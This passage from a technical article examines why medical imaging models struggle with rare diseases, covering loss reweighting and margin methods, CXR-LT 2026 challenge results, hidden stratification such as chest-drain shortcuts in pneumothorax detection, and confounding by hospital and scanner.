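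With limited data, the loss weights also influence which features the network learns, at least early in training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights' effect on a model fades with each pass through the data. Once a network has fitted all its training images, the loss on each one is close to zero, and multiplying it by 999 leaves it close to zero. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large network parameters) and batch normalisation (a rescaling of values inside the network) restored some of the effect, but dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) did not.

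Weighting therefore helps least when the model has already memorised the rare cases. It also amplifies labelling errors. If only 15 percent of the positive labels for a rare finding are correct, as in the earlier example of labelling software, most of the extra weight on positives goes to mislabelled cases.

Pham and colleagues weighted whole findings, positives and negatives alike. This leaves the balance within a finding as it was, but gives the rare finding more influence on the features that all the findings share. For a finding with *n* positive images, the weight is based on

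(1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.9999

A further exponent controls the strength of the correction. With an exponent of 1, a finding with 10 positives gets about 630 times the weight of one with 10,000, compared with 1,000 times under simple inverse-frequency weighting. A finding with 10,000 positives gets only about 1.6 times the weight of one with 100,000, compared with 10 times under inverse-frequency weighting. The reasoning is that each extra image of a common finding adds less than the one before.

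### Asymmetric loss

Asymmetric loss reduces the influence of negatives that the model already scores correctly. *Projection-Aware Multi-Label and Zero-Shot Chest X-Ray Classification* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form. If *p* is the model's score, the loss on a positive is −(1 − *p*)^γ₊ ln *p*, and the loss on a negative is −*p*^γ₋ ln(1 − *p*). Developers set γ₋ higher than γ₊. With γ₋ = 4, a healthy image that scores 0.1 keeps only one ten-thousandth of its ordinary loss, while one that scores 0.9 keeps about two-thirds. Thousands of easy healthy images therefore no longer outweigh the few positives during training.

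If the report-reading software misses a patient's disease and labels the image negative, a good model still gives the image a high score. The formula treats the image as a difficult negative and keeps most of its loss, so training continues to push down the score of a true case.

Sulake's network reached a mean average precision of only 0.067 with asymmetric loss, against 0.325 with plain cross-entropy. He suspects that the default settings suppressed the signal from the positive cases, but he had set γ₊ to 0, which leaves the positives at full weight. A problem elsewhere in the training setup seems at least as likely, since the teams in third and fourth place used asymmetric loss and reached 0.460 and 0.430 on the final test.

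### Margin losses

A margin loss trains the model to give rare positives higher scores. During training, it subtracts a fixed margin from the model's raw score for each positive, so the model has to raise that score by the same amount to compensate. No margin is subtracted on new images, so true cases that resemble the training cases keep the increase.

Sulake used a version called LDAM, in which the margin is proportional to 1/*n*^¼, where *n* is the number of positive cases. A finding with 10 positives gets a margin 5.6 times as large as one with 10,000. He added class weights only after 60 percent of training, so the network could first learn general features. On one network, the combination raised mean average precision from 0.325 to 0.424. The average F1 score, which uses a fixed threshold, fell from 0.322 to 0.268, so the ranking improved but the yes-or-no answers got worse. Sulake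 recommends the method as the default for such data and writes that its advantage held on every network, but his published comparison with other losses covers only this network.

A margin pushes known cases further from the healthy images but does little for a patient whose disease looks different. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) argues that the margin in LDAM packs a class's training examples more tightly together but doesn't really enlarge the region that a rare class occupies in feature space.

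### Adjusting the finished scores

Logit adjustment applies Bayes' rule directly. A logit is the raw score that a model converts to a probability, and for a yes-or-no finding it is the log odds. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit, which removes the advantage that common classes get from their frequency. The method is designed to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. The paper also offers a version that builds the adjustment into the training loss.

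This method is for tasks in which every image belongs to exactly one class, so the shift can change which class the model predicts. In a chest X-ray model that scores each finding separately, the equivalent for a finding with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is to add 6.9 to its predicted log odds, which is the same as lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.001. This can raise sensitivity greatly, but it can't change AUROC or average precision, because the images stay in the same order.

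The lower threshold can produce many false alarms. Suppose it gives a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent each. In 10,000 examinations with ten true cases, the model finds nine of them and raises 999 false alarms.

The adjustment also relies on the likelihood ratio the model has learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) notes that correcting by class frequency assumes the model's underlying probabilities are accurate. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies a related assumption, that the training cases of a class look like the test cases. With ten training images, perhaps from two patients, neither assumption is safe, so the adjusted estimate can still be wrong even when the correction for class frequency is right.

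Retraining only the final layer, as Kang and colleagues did, can change how the model ranks images by combining existing features in new ways, but it can't add a feature that the frozen layers don't compute. In Sulake's tests on chest X-rays, the benefit was small and unreliable. Mean average precision rose from 0.424 to 0.430 on one network and from 0.486 to 0.504 on another, but fell from 0.487 to 0.454 on a third.

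### Good ranking, few flags

The CXR-LT 2026 challenge tested most of these remedies on the same data. In its main task, teams trained their models on the 142,928 PadChest X-rays, and the organisers scored them on 1,400 test images. The table gives averages over the 30 findings for the six leading entries. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivity and positive predictive value at a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every finding.

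| Place | AUROC | Mean average precision | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.926 | 0.585 | 0.296 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 0.483 | 0.267 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.460 | 0.505 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.430 | 0.207 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.395 | 0.061 | 0.368 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.236 | 0.520 | 0.168 |

The winning model ranked images very well but missed about 70 percent of the true cases of an average finding. The sixth-placed model was by far the worst of the six at ranking images and had the highest sensitivity. A model can easily reach high sensitivity at a fixed threshold by giving all images high scores, and the sixth-placed model's positive predictive value of 0.168 suggests that it did this.

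Much of the winner's low sensitivity therefore probably comes from the threshold. The teams knew that the ranking depended on mean average precision, so they had little reason to tune their scores for a threshold of 0.5. Sulake's fifth-placed model had a sensitivity of only 6 percent. It often responded to the correct part of the X-ray but gave a score close to the threshold, and many of those cases went unflagged. He suggests choosing a separate threshold for each finding.

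This entry's mean average precision fell from 0.522 on the development images, where teams could check their scores repeatedly, to 0.395 on the final test. Sulake blames overfitting, poor calibration and poor thresholds. But thresholds can't explain the drop, because average precision depends only on how the model ranks the images. The ranking must have been worse on the new images. Bad luck with a few very rare findings may also have contributed.

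### Does accuracy fall with frequency?

The competition began in 2023 with X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 26 findings, and the top four teams reached a mean average precision of 0.349 to 0.372. In 2024 the organisers added 19 rare findings, five of them without training labels. According to Lin and colleagues, the best score on the 40 findings with training labels was 0.281, but the leading teams still reached about 0.37 on the original 26. The drop therefore came from the new findings rather than from weaker models. The 2024 winner scored 0.567 on findings present in more than 10 percent of training images, 0.263 on those in 1 to 10 percent, and 0.136 on those in less than 1 percent. The 2026 edition used a different archive, different findings and different test labels, so its higher scores don't measure progress.

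For 2026, Dong and colleagues again grouped the findings by frequency. The table shows average precision for the first two teams.

| Frequency | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 |

Average precision would fall with frequency even if the models recognised every finding equally well, though the organisers may be right to blame the decline on the difficulty of learning rare findings. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.92 and an average precision of 0.33 at a prevalence of 2 percent. If sick patients and healthy patients are each spread across the score bands in the same proportions as before, average precision is 0.77 at a prevalence of 20 percent and 0.06 at 0.2 percent, while AUROC stays at 0.92. The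 winner's average precision fell much less, from 0.734 to 0.468.

Average precision by group therefore can't show whether the models learned rare findings less well. A fairer comparison would use AUROC for each finding, or recalculate average precision as if all findings had the same prevalence. Dong and colleagues report AUROC only as an average over all 30 findings.

Scores also vary widely within the rare group. The winner scored 0.931 for central venous catheters (tubes in a large vein) and 0.899 for sternotomy (visible as wires in the breastbone after heart surgery), but only 0.155 for bronchiectasis (widened airways) and 0.129 for a mass. Metal wires look much the same in every patient, while masses differ in size, shape and position. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for a uniform finding but too few for a varied one. Differences in label quality could produce a similar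 pattern, since labels taken from reports are more likely to be correct for a catheter than for a faint mass.

The very rare group has so few test cases that its scores are close to meaningless. Suppose a finding has two positive images in the test set. A model that ranks them first and third gets an average precision of 0.833, while one that ranks them second and third gets 0.583. The first two teams had these scores for subcutaneous emphysema, so the whole difference between them may come from one X-ray being ranked one place lower. For hydropneumothorax, the two teams scored 1.000 and 0.013.

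Six of the 30 findings belong to this group, and they account for about 97 percent of the winner's lead. On the other 24, the winner averages 0.525 and the runner-up 0.522. The winning team, Pham and colleagues, used resampling, weights and margins. Cho, Kim and colleagues, who came second, report neither resampling nor reweighting for this task. They trained separate models for frontal and side views and averaged several networks. Because the two entries also differed in pretraining and network design, the near tie doesn't prove that the remedies are useless. A fair test would train one network with and without each remedy, but Pham and colleagues report no such comparison.

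## Rare subtypes hidden inside a common label

Resampling, loss weights and margins all rely on a count of cases per label, so they can help a rare disease only if it has its own label. Many rare diseases instead share a label, such as "lung cancer" or "fracture", with more common conditions that look different on a scan. A dataset can therefore hold thousands of positive images for a label but only a few of the rare disease.

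The distinct groups of cases within a label are called subclasses. Hidden stratification occurs when a model does well on some subclasses and badly on others, and the labels don't record which subclass each case belongs to. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), first posted in 2019, is the founding study of the problem in medical imaging.

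In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a model and a group of doctors who each detect 95 percent of cancers. One cancer in 20 is an aggressive type for which any delay shortens the patient's life. The doctors have trained hard to recognise this type, so the cancers they miss are mostly slow-growing. The model has had no such training and could miss every aggressive cancer while still detecting 95 percent overall.

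### Why training favours the larger subclass

Suppose the label "cancer" covers 950 images of a common type and 50 of a rare one. In the average loss on positives, the common type has 19 times the weight of the rare type. Multiplying the loss of every positive by 10 leaves that ratio unchanged. To correct it, the developers would have to know which 50 images show the rare type.

*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) illustrates the result with points on a plane. Each of two classes has one large and one small group of points, and the model has to separate the classes with a straight line. The line with the lowest average loss separates the large groups well but puts both small groups on the wrong side. Another line would handle all four groups acceptably, but ordinary training doesn't choose it because its average loss is higher. In this example the model has all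 the information it needs to recognise the small groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five subclasses of equal size. They trained a network on the broad labels only, then removed three-quarters of the dolphin images from the training set and trained again. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78 to 64 percent, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69 to 65 percent. When they did the same with mountains, accuracy on that subclass fell from 90 to 71 percent, while accuracy on the broad class fell by 5 percentage points. In both cases, a developer who saw only the broad scores would have missed most of the decline in the subclass.

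### Hip fractures

The first medical test used a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The model had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.994. Oakden-Rayner sorted the 643 fractures by location and by how far the broken ends had moved apart, and the team compared the model's sensitivity across the groups.

| Fractures | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
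| Subcapital (just below the ball of the joint) | 169 | 0.987 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Pertrochanteric (through the bony bumps below the neck) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subtrochanteric (below the bumps) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 1.000 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

The model did significantly worse on cervical and subtle fractures than on fractures overall. It missed about 12 fractures in total, and about seven of those were cervical, although only one fracture in eight was of that type. The two groups may overlap, since every fracture has both a location and a degree of displacement. (The counts and sensitivities don't quite fit together. No whole number of cases out of 29 gives 0.957, for example, so the team may have calculated the two columns on slightly different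 images.)

Much of the trouble with cervical fractures seems to come from where the threshold was set. The AUROCs of the subclasses did not differ significantly. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the unaffected patients, the model caught all the cervical fractures but only 95 percent of the subtle ones. The other 5 percent scored lower than half of the unaffected patients, so no practical threshold would catch them.

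A hip-fracture model trained on data from the same hospital later outperformed radiologists in a comparison. But MobiHealthNews reported that further testing found mistakes that would make it unsafe to use.

### Chest drains as a shortcut

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air around the lung. Many stored X-rays of pneumothorax come from patients who already have a drain, and the drain is much easier to see than the edge of a partly collapsed lung. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by responding to the drain. The drain is then a shortcut, an image feature that goes with the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. (Marks that identify a hospital or scanner can serve as shortcuts too.)

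A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax fails on the patients who most need a diagnosis. If a patient has a drain, a doctor has usually found the pneumothorax already. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but the X-ray shows no drain for the model to detect.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem by reviewing the errors of a copy of CheXNet, a model trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80 percent of them. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall. If both groups were compared against the same images, the overall figure would be about 0.91 rather than 0.87, but the gap between the groups is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

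Positive predictive value also differed, at 0.90 in patients with a drain and 0.60 in those without. Some of this difference is probably because pneumothorax is more common in patients with a drain.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, another large public collection, fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, taken with patients lying down. A tube was visible in 75 percent of images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13 percent of images without a pneumothorax.

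Given those two percentages, a program that detected only tubes would have a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 87 percent, for an AUROC of about 0.81. The established algorithms, trained only on public data without outlines of the disease, reached 0.778 at most. On pneumothoraces without a tube, the tube detector would score about 0.44, which is worse than guessing. An overall AUROC of 0.8 on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise a collapsed lung.

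### Rare subclasses that models detect well

Rarity alone doesn't predict which subclasses a model will miss. Subtrochanteric fractures were the rarest by location in the Adelaide data, yet the model detected them better than the more common cervical fractures. This is weak evidence, because the data included only 29 subtrochanteric fractures. The model missed one, so its true sensitivity for them could be from about 82 to almost 100 percent.

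A stronger example comes from MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. The model's AUROC was 0.91 for abnormal cases overall. It was 0.98 for cases with metal hardware, such as plates and screws, which made up 11 percent of the abnormal cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 percent.

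The smallest of the three subclasses was thus the easiest for the model, and the largest was the hardest. Metal is brighter than anything else on an X-ray, while worn joints can look nearly normal. The labels for worn joints were also poor. A radiologist who rechecked the images found that only 60 percent of the degenerative cases had been labeled "abnormal", compared with 92 percent of the fractures. The original radiologists had probably not marked wear and tear that didn't matter to the patient.

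Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four causes of poor performance on a subclass:

- **Low prevalence**, as with the dolphins and mountains after most of their training images had gone.
- **Poor labels.** Giving a quarter of the mountain photographs a random label cut accuracy on mountains from 90 to 73 percent, almost as much as removing three-quarters of them.
- **Subtle signs**, as in fractures that have barely moved.
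- **Shortcuts**, which hurt the cases that lack the misleading feature.

The CIFAR-100 experiments tested low prevalence and poor labels separately, but the medical examples mix several causes, so they can't show how much each one contributes. For example, untreated pneumothoraces are a minority in ChestX-ray14, are often hard to see, and lack the shortcut. Even in CIFAR-100, before any images were removed and all subclasses were the same size, accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below that of its broad class.

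Mammography models also seem more likely to miss subtle signs. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models missed abnormalities more often when they involved architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

A model may therefore need few training images to detect a rare disease with an obvious sign, as the results for catheters and breastbone wires in CXR-LT 2026 also suggested. It is much more likely to miss a rare disease that looks almost normal, especially if radiologists often leave the disease out of their reports.

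### Labelling the subclasses

The most direct way to find a weak subclass is to label the subclasses in the test set and measure the model's performance on each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion. It requires no change to the training data, and it produced the hip-fracture results. However, it can only find subclasses that someone has thought to label, and there are too many to test them all. One skin cancer dataset has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 140 cases per category, so testing every category that precisely would take about 280,000 confirmed cases.

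Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest testing only subclasses that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be difficult for a model. Professional bodies would draw up the list for each task, and regulators would ask for results on it. For example, developers would have to report how a pneumothorax detector performs on cases without chest drains, and how a fracture detector performs on subtle fractures. This is a sensible way to spend a limited labelling budget, although developers would still have to collect extra cases of the rarest diseases.

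Software can now do some of the labelling. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that trained in half an hour on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1 percent. But drains are easy to detect, and a detector for subtle fractures would probably do poorly on the same images as the model it was supposed to check.

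### Reviewing the errors

An expert can instead look through a model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the drain problem was found. This approach, called error auditing, doesn't require a list of subclasses in advance, but the expert has to notice the pattern, and a rare disease produces few errors. Suppose a model misses 200 cases in a test, including five of the ten cases of one rare disease. The expert would have to spot those five among the 200 and know that the test set contained only ten cases of the disease.

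Images that people find easy can help reveal gaps in an AI's training. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared 26 radiologists with an AI system on a test modelled on a UK qualifying exam for radiologists. For each of 148 images, more than 90 percent of the radiologists were right, but the AI got 14 of those images wrong. One of the 14 showed a pelvis with Paget's disease, which thickens and enlarges bone. The AI had no training on the disease and called the image normal.

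### Clustering the images

The third approach is to let a program sort the images into groups and then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a simple clustering method, to group images by the similarity of their features in the model under test. This worked well for pneumothorax: only 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error cluster.

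Clustering failed to separate the subclasses in MURA. Hardware made up 29 percent of one cluster and 26 percent of the other, even though the model was far better at detecting hardware than worn joints. Clustering can separate a subclass only if the model's features distinguish it, and a model may miss a disease because it has no feature for it. The team also ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, so it could not have detected a disease with ten test cases as a separate cluster.

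In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues combined the scores of the model under test with features from CLIP, a separate model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. A program then used this combination to sort the images into 15 groups. The program needs no disease labels to form the groups, but measuring accuracy within them still requires labels.

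To check the method, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, mostly on images with the disease. The program had no information about the marks, but the groups it formed reproduced the differences in accuracy that the marks had caused. On unaltered X-rays used to detect an enlarged heart, it repeatedly found groups with an accuracy below 60 percent, while most groups reached about 90 percent. Sorting patients by sex, age or ethnicity revealed no such weak groups.

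*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) extended the work and reported sensitivities from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 groups. This range exaggerates the problem, because the program uses the model's own scores to form the groups. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of 0.02, and the main trait its images shared was a high score. Any collection of images that a model flags will show high sensitivity and low specificity, even if the model works equally well for every kind of patient. The high-scoring group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

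Some groups had no clear explanation. Two with similar recorded traits, for example, differed by 24 points in sensitivity. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that clinicians may not be able to tell from groups like these what went wrong. Their method sorts images by named properties, such as age group and type of view, which software estimates from the image. The results are easier to interpret, but a disease subtype stays hidden if it isn't among the named properties.

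Finding a group on which a model does poorly doesn't guarantee a better model. Sohoni and colleagues trained models to do well on the worst-performing of the clusters they had found. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 60.7 to 83.3 percent, but on skin lesions that had needed a biopsy, AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.876. Bissoto and colleagues used a similar technique on a group of images, many of which showed pacemakers. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker images rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent, but the test included only 200 of these images, so the gain could be due to chance.

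These methods are also poorly suited to rare diseases. The smallest of the 15 groups had 223 images, or 1 percent of the test set. A disease present in one image per thousand would account for about 22 images, which the program would most likely have put into a larger group.

### Models that work without the drain

Better training can weaken the drain shortcut. An early algorithm by Rueckel and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.601 for those without. For a later version, they used positive training images only if someone had outlined the edge of the collapsed lung, so the algorithm could learn where the disease was. The scores rose to 0.892 and 0.831, and the gap shrank by more than half. The later version also trained on images from more hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.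 Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes imaging equipment.

Graf, Sitek and colleagues, mostly from IBM, took a different approach in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020). Their system first locates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance on x-rays with and without chest tubes.

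The most detailed counter-evidence concerns Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains and pneumothorax as separate findings. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 examinations that three chest radiologists had labelled. They looked separately at tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side.

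| Patients | Simple pneumothorax: cases | AUROC | Tension pneumothorax: cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

The model did as well on patients without a drain as on those with one, so hidden stratification is not inevitable. Performance dropped most for patients who were not upright. Position was the only one of these properties not labelled in training, which Seah and colleagues consider circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. But a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, so the drop might have occurred even with a label for position. The study had no comparison model trained on broad labels, so it can't show that the detailed labels helped.

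Annalise.ai, the developer, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, worked for the company or were on secondment to it. The test images came from different patients than the training images but from the same population, so the study did not test whether the result holds elsewhere. It also compared only AUROCs, which can miss differences in sensitivity. In the Adelaide hip data, the subclasses differed in sensitivity even though their AUROCs did not differ significantly.

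Gipson, Tang and colleagues, including Seah, tested the same version of the software on 1,404 injured patients in Melbourne who had been X-rayed lying down (*Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, 2022). Every patient also had a CT scan within 24 hours, which can reveal pneumothoraces that an X-ray misses. The software detected 39.2 percent of the pneumothoraces found on CT, while radiologists reading the same X-rays detected 33.1 percent. The software's AUROC was still 0.926 and it raised only two false alarms, so a lower threshold would have caught more cases.

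Some of the missed pneumothoraces were probably invisible on the X-ray. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists, who could consult a CT report only if the patient had one, may have missed subtle cases, especially in patients lying down. If the radiologists labelled such a case negative, the software was scored as correct when it didn't flag it.

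## Patient and scanner diversity in small datasets

A model can also fail on a particular kind of patient or scanner, even when the disease is the same. The Annalise pneumothorax detector, for example, did slightly worse on patients who were not upright. A training set therefore needs patients who vary in age, sex, ancestry, other illnesses and stage of disease, and images that vary in scanner make, protocol, view, resolution and contrast.

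### Two hundred cases in 32 groups

Four scanner makers, two sexes and four age bands make 32 combinations. If 200 cases of a rare disease are spread evenly across them, each combination gets about six. Adding three grades of severity would make 96 combinations, with about two cases each. With ten cases, at least 22 of the original 32 combinations would be empty.

Real cases are not spread evenly across scanners and disease stages. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) used 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners, covering four stages of scarring. Each combination of scanner and stage had an average of 38 examinations, but one scanner had only five patients at the mildest stage.

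Counting combinations of age and scanner exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a model may not need to see every combination. If age and scanner affect the image independently, a model can learn the effect of age from patients imaged on one scanner, and the effect of a second scanner from younger patients imaged on both. It may then cope with an older patient on the second scanner without having seen one. But if all the older patients in the training set were imaged on one scanner and all the younger patients on the other, the model can't separate the two effects.

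Image sources usually differ in several ways at once. In CXR-LT 2026, Dong and colleagues found that their two sources of test images differed in institution, prevalence, view, resolution and brightness. Geographic variety is also limited. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) cite an estimate that more than half of the clinical datasets behind medical AI come from the United States or China.

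### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Rare cases often come from a referral centre, while the unaffected patients used for comparison (controls) come from elsewhere. Suppose a developer collects 200 cases of a rare tumour, 180 of them from one centre, and 2,000 controls, 100 of them from that centre. The centre's images all share a recognisable feature, such as a style of lettering or a certain sharpness.

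If a property of one centre's images appears in 90 percent of the tumour cases and 5 percent of the controls, it counts as evidence for the tumour with a likelihood ratio of 18. The tumour itself may be small and look different in every patient, so training favours the centre's property over the tumour's appearance.

A model that recognised only the referral centre, and not the disease, would still do well on a test set split off from the same collection, with a sensitivity of 90 percent, a specificity of 95 percent and an AUROC of about 0.93. In use, it would flag every patient at the referral centre and nobody at the other hospitals.

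The mechanism is the same as with chest drains, except that the developer created the association by combining the sources. In 2020, when COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that COVID-19 detectors relied on such confounding features and failed at new hospitals. They describe the way developers had gathered the training data as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts, and warn that developers collect data for other diseases the same way.

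Careful collection can avoid at least some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast helped distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. The same checks found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

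The best-known study of this effect, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

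A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH test images and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

The researchers then trained a pneumonia model on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together.

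| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The pooled score of 0.931 was inflated, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana is not evidence that the model lost skill at a new hospital. The model scored slightly lower at Mount Sinai alone than in Indiana, and lower still at the NIH. Many of the pairs in the pooled score compared a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai with an unaffected patient from the NIH, and a model can rank these correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

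In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5 percent, the AUROC was 0.739 on their pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 percent and the NIH 0.1 percent, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

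Training at a single hospital doesn't rule out the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could classify scans as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Three scanners and a software error

A neural network can identify an image's source even after markers and borders are removed. Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each of four public chest X-ray collections, converted them to the same format and size, and deleted everything except the heart and lungs. A network still identified the collection with an average F1 of 0.99. From the organ outlines alone, it reached 0.89. Outlines contain no scanner noise or texture, so some of the signal probably comes from the patients and how they were positioned.

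Pritha and colleagues tested how much this matters for a small dataset. They tested models first on new patients from scanners in the training data, then on patients from a scanner left out of training. They mainly measured the share of patient pairs that a model put in the right order of severity. The share of patients with cirrhosis, the most severe stage of scarring, was 38, 61 and 52 percent on the three scanners, so a model could have scored better by recognising the scanner. To prevent this, they compared only patients from the same scanner.

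A deep learning model scored 0.750 on scanners represented in its training data and 0.646 on new ones (0.5 is chance). A simpler model, based on measurements of the liver's shape and texture, fell from 0.723 to 0.561. Some of the decline may reflect smaller training sets, since leaving out the scanner with the most patients removes half of them.

Testing on the held-out scanner also exposed a programming error. Software that was supposed to crop each scan to the liver had missed the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations, and most of the measurements for those patients had defaulted to zero. Of the affected patients, 74 of the 93 on the two training scanners had cirrhosis, compared with none of the 22 on the held-out scanner. The simpler model could therefore learn during training that zeros meant cirrhosis. Its AUROC for cirrhosis on the held-out scanner was 0.171, far worse than guessing.

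The ordinary test had given 0.726 for the same scanner because affected patients from that scanner were also in the training set. After the researchers fixed the error, the two scores were 0.519 and 0.568. The third scanner supplied only 73 examinations, and the researchers had already used its data to guide development of the models, so its exact scores deserve little weight. But the ordinary test had still failed to reveal that a quarter of the model's input was wrong.

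### Patients whose disease models miss more often

Patient diversity matters because models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models labelled an abnormal X-ray "no finding". In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, this error was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often more common still among patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

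Pooling three US collections, 707,626 images in total, did not remove the pattern for women and young patients. The other two collections did not record race in the version used. The NIH images alone showed a different pattern, with the highest rates in men and in patients over 80, although the test set had few images from the oldest patients.

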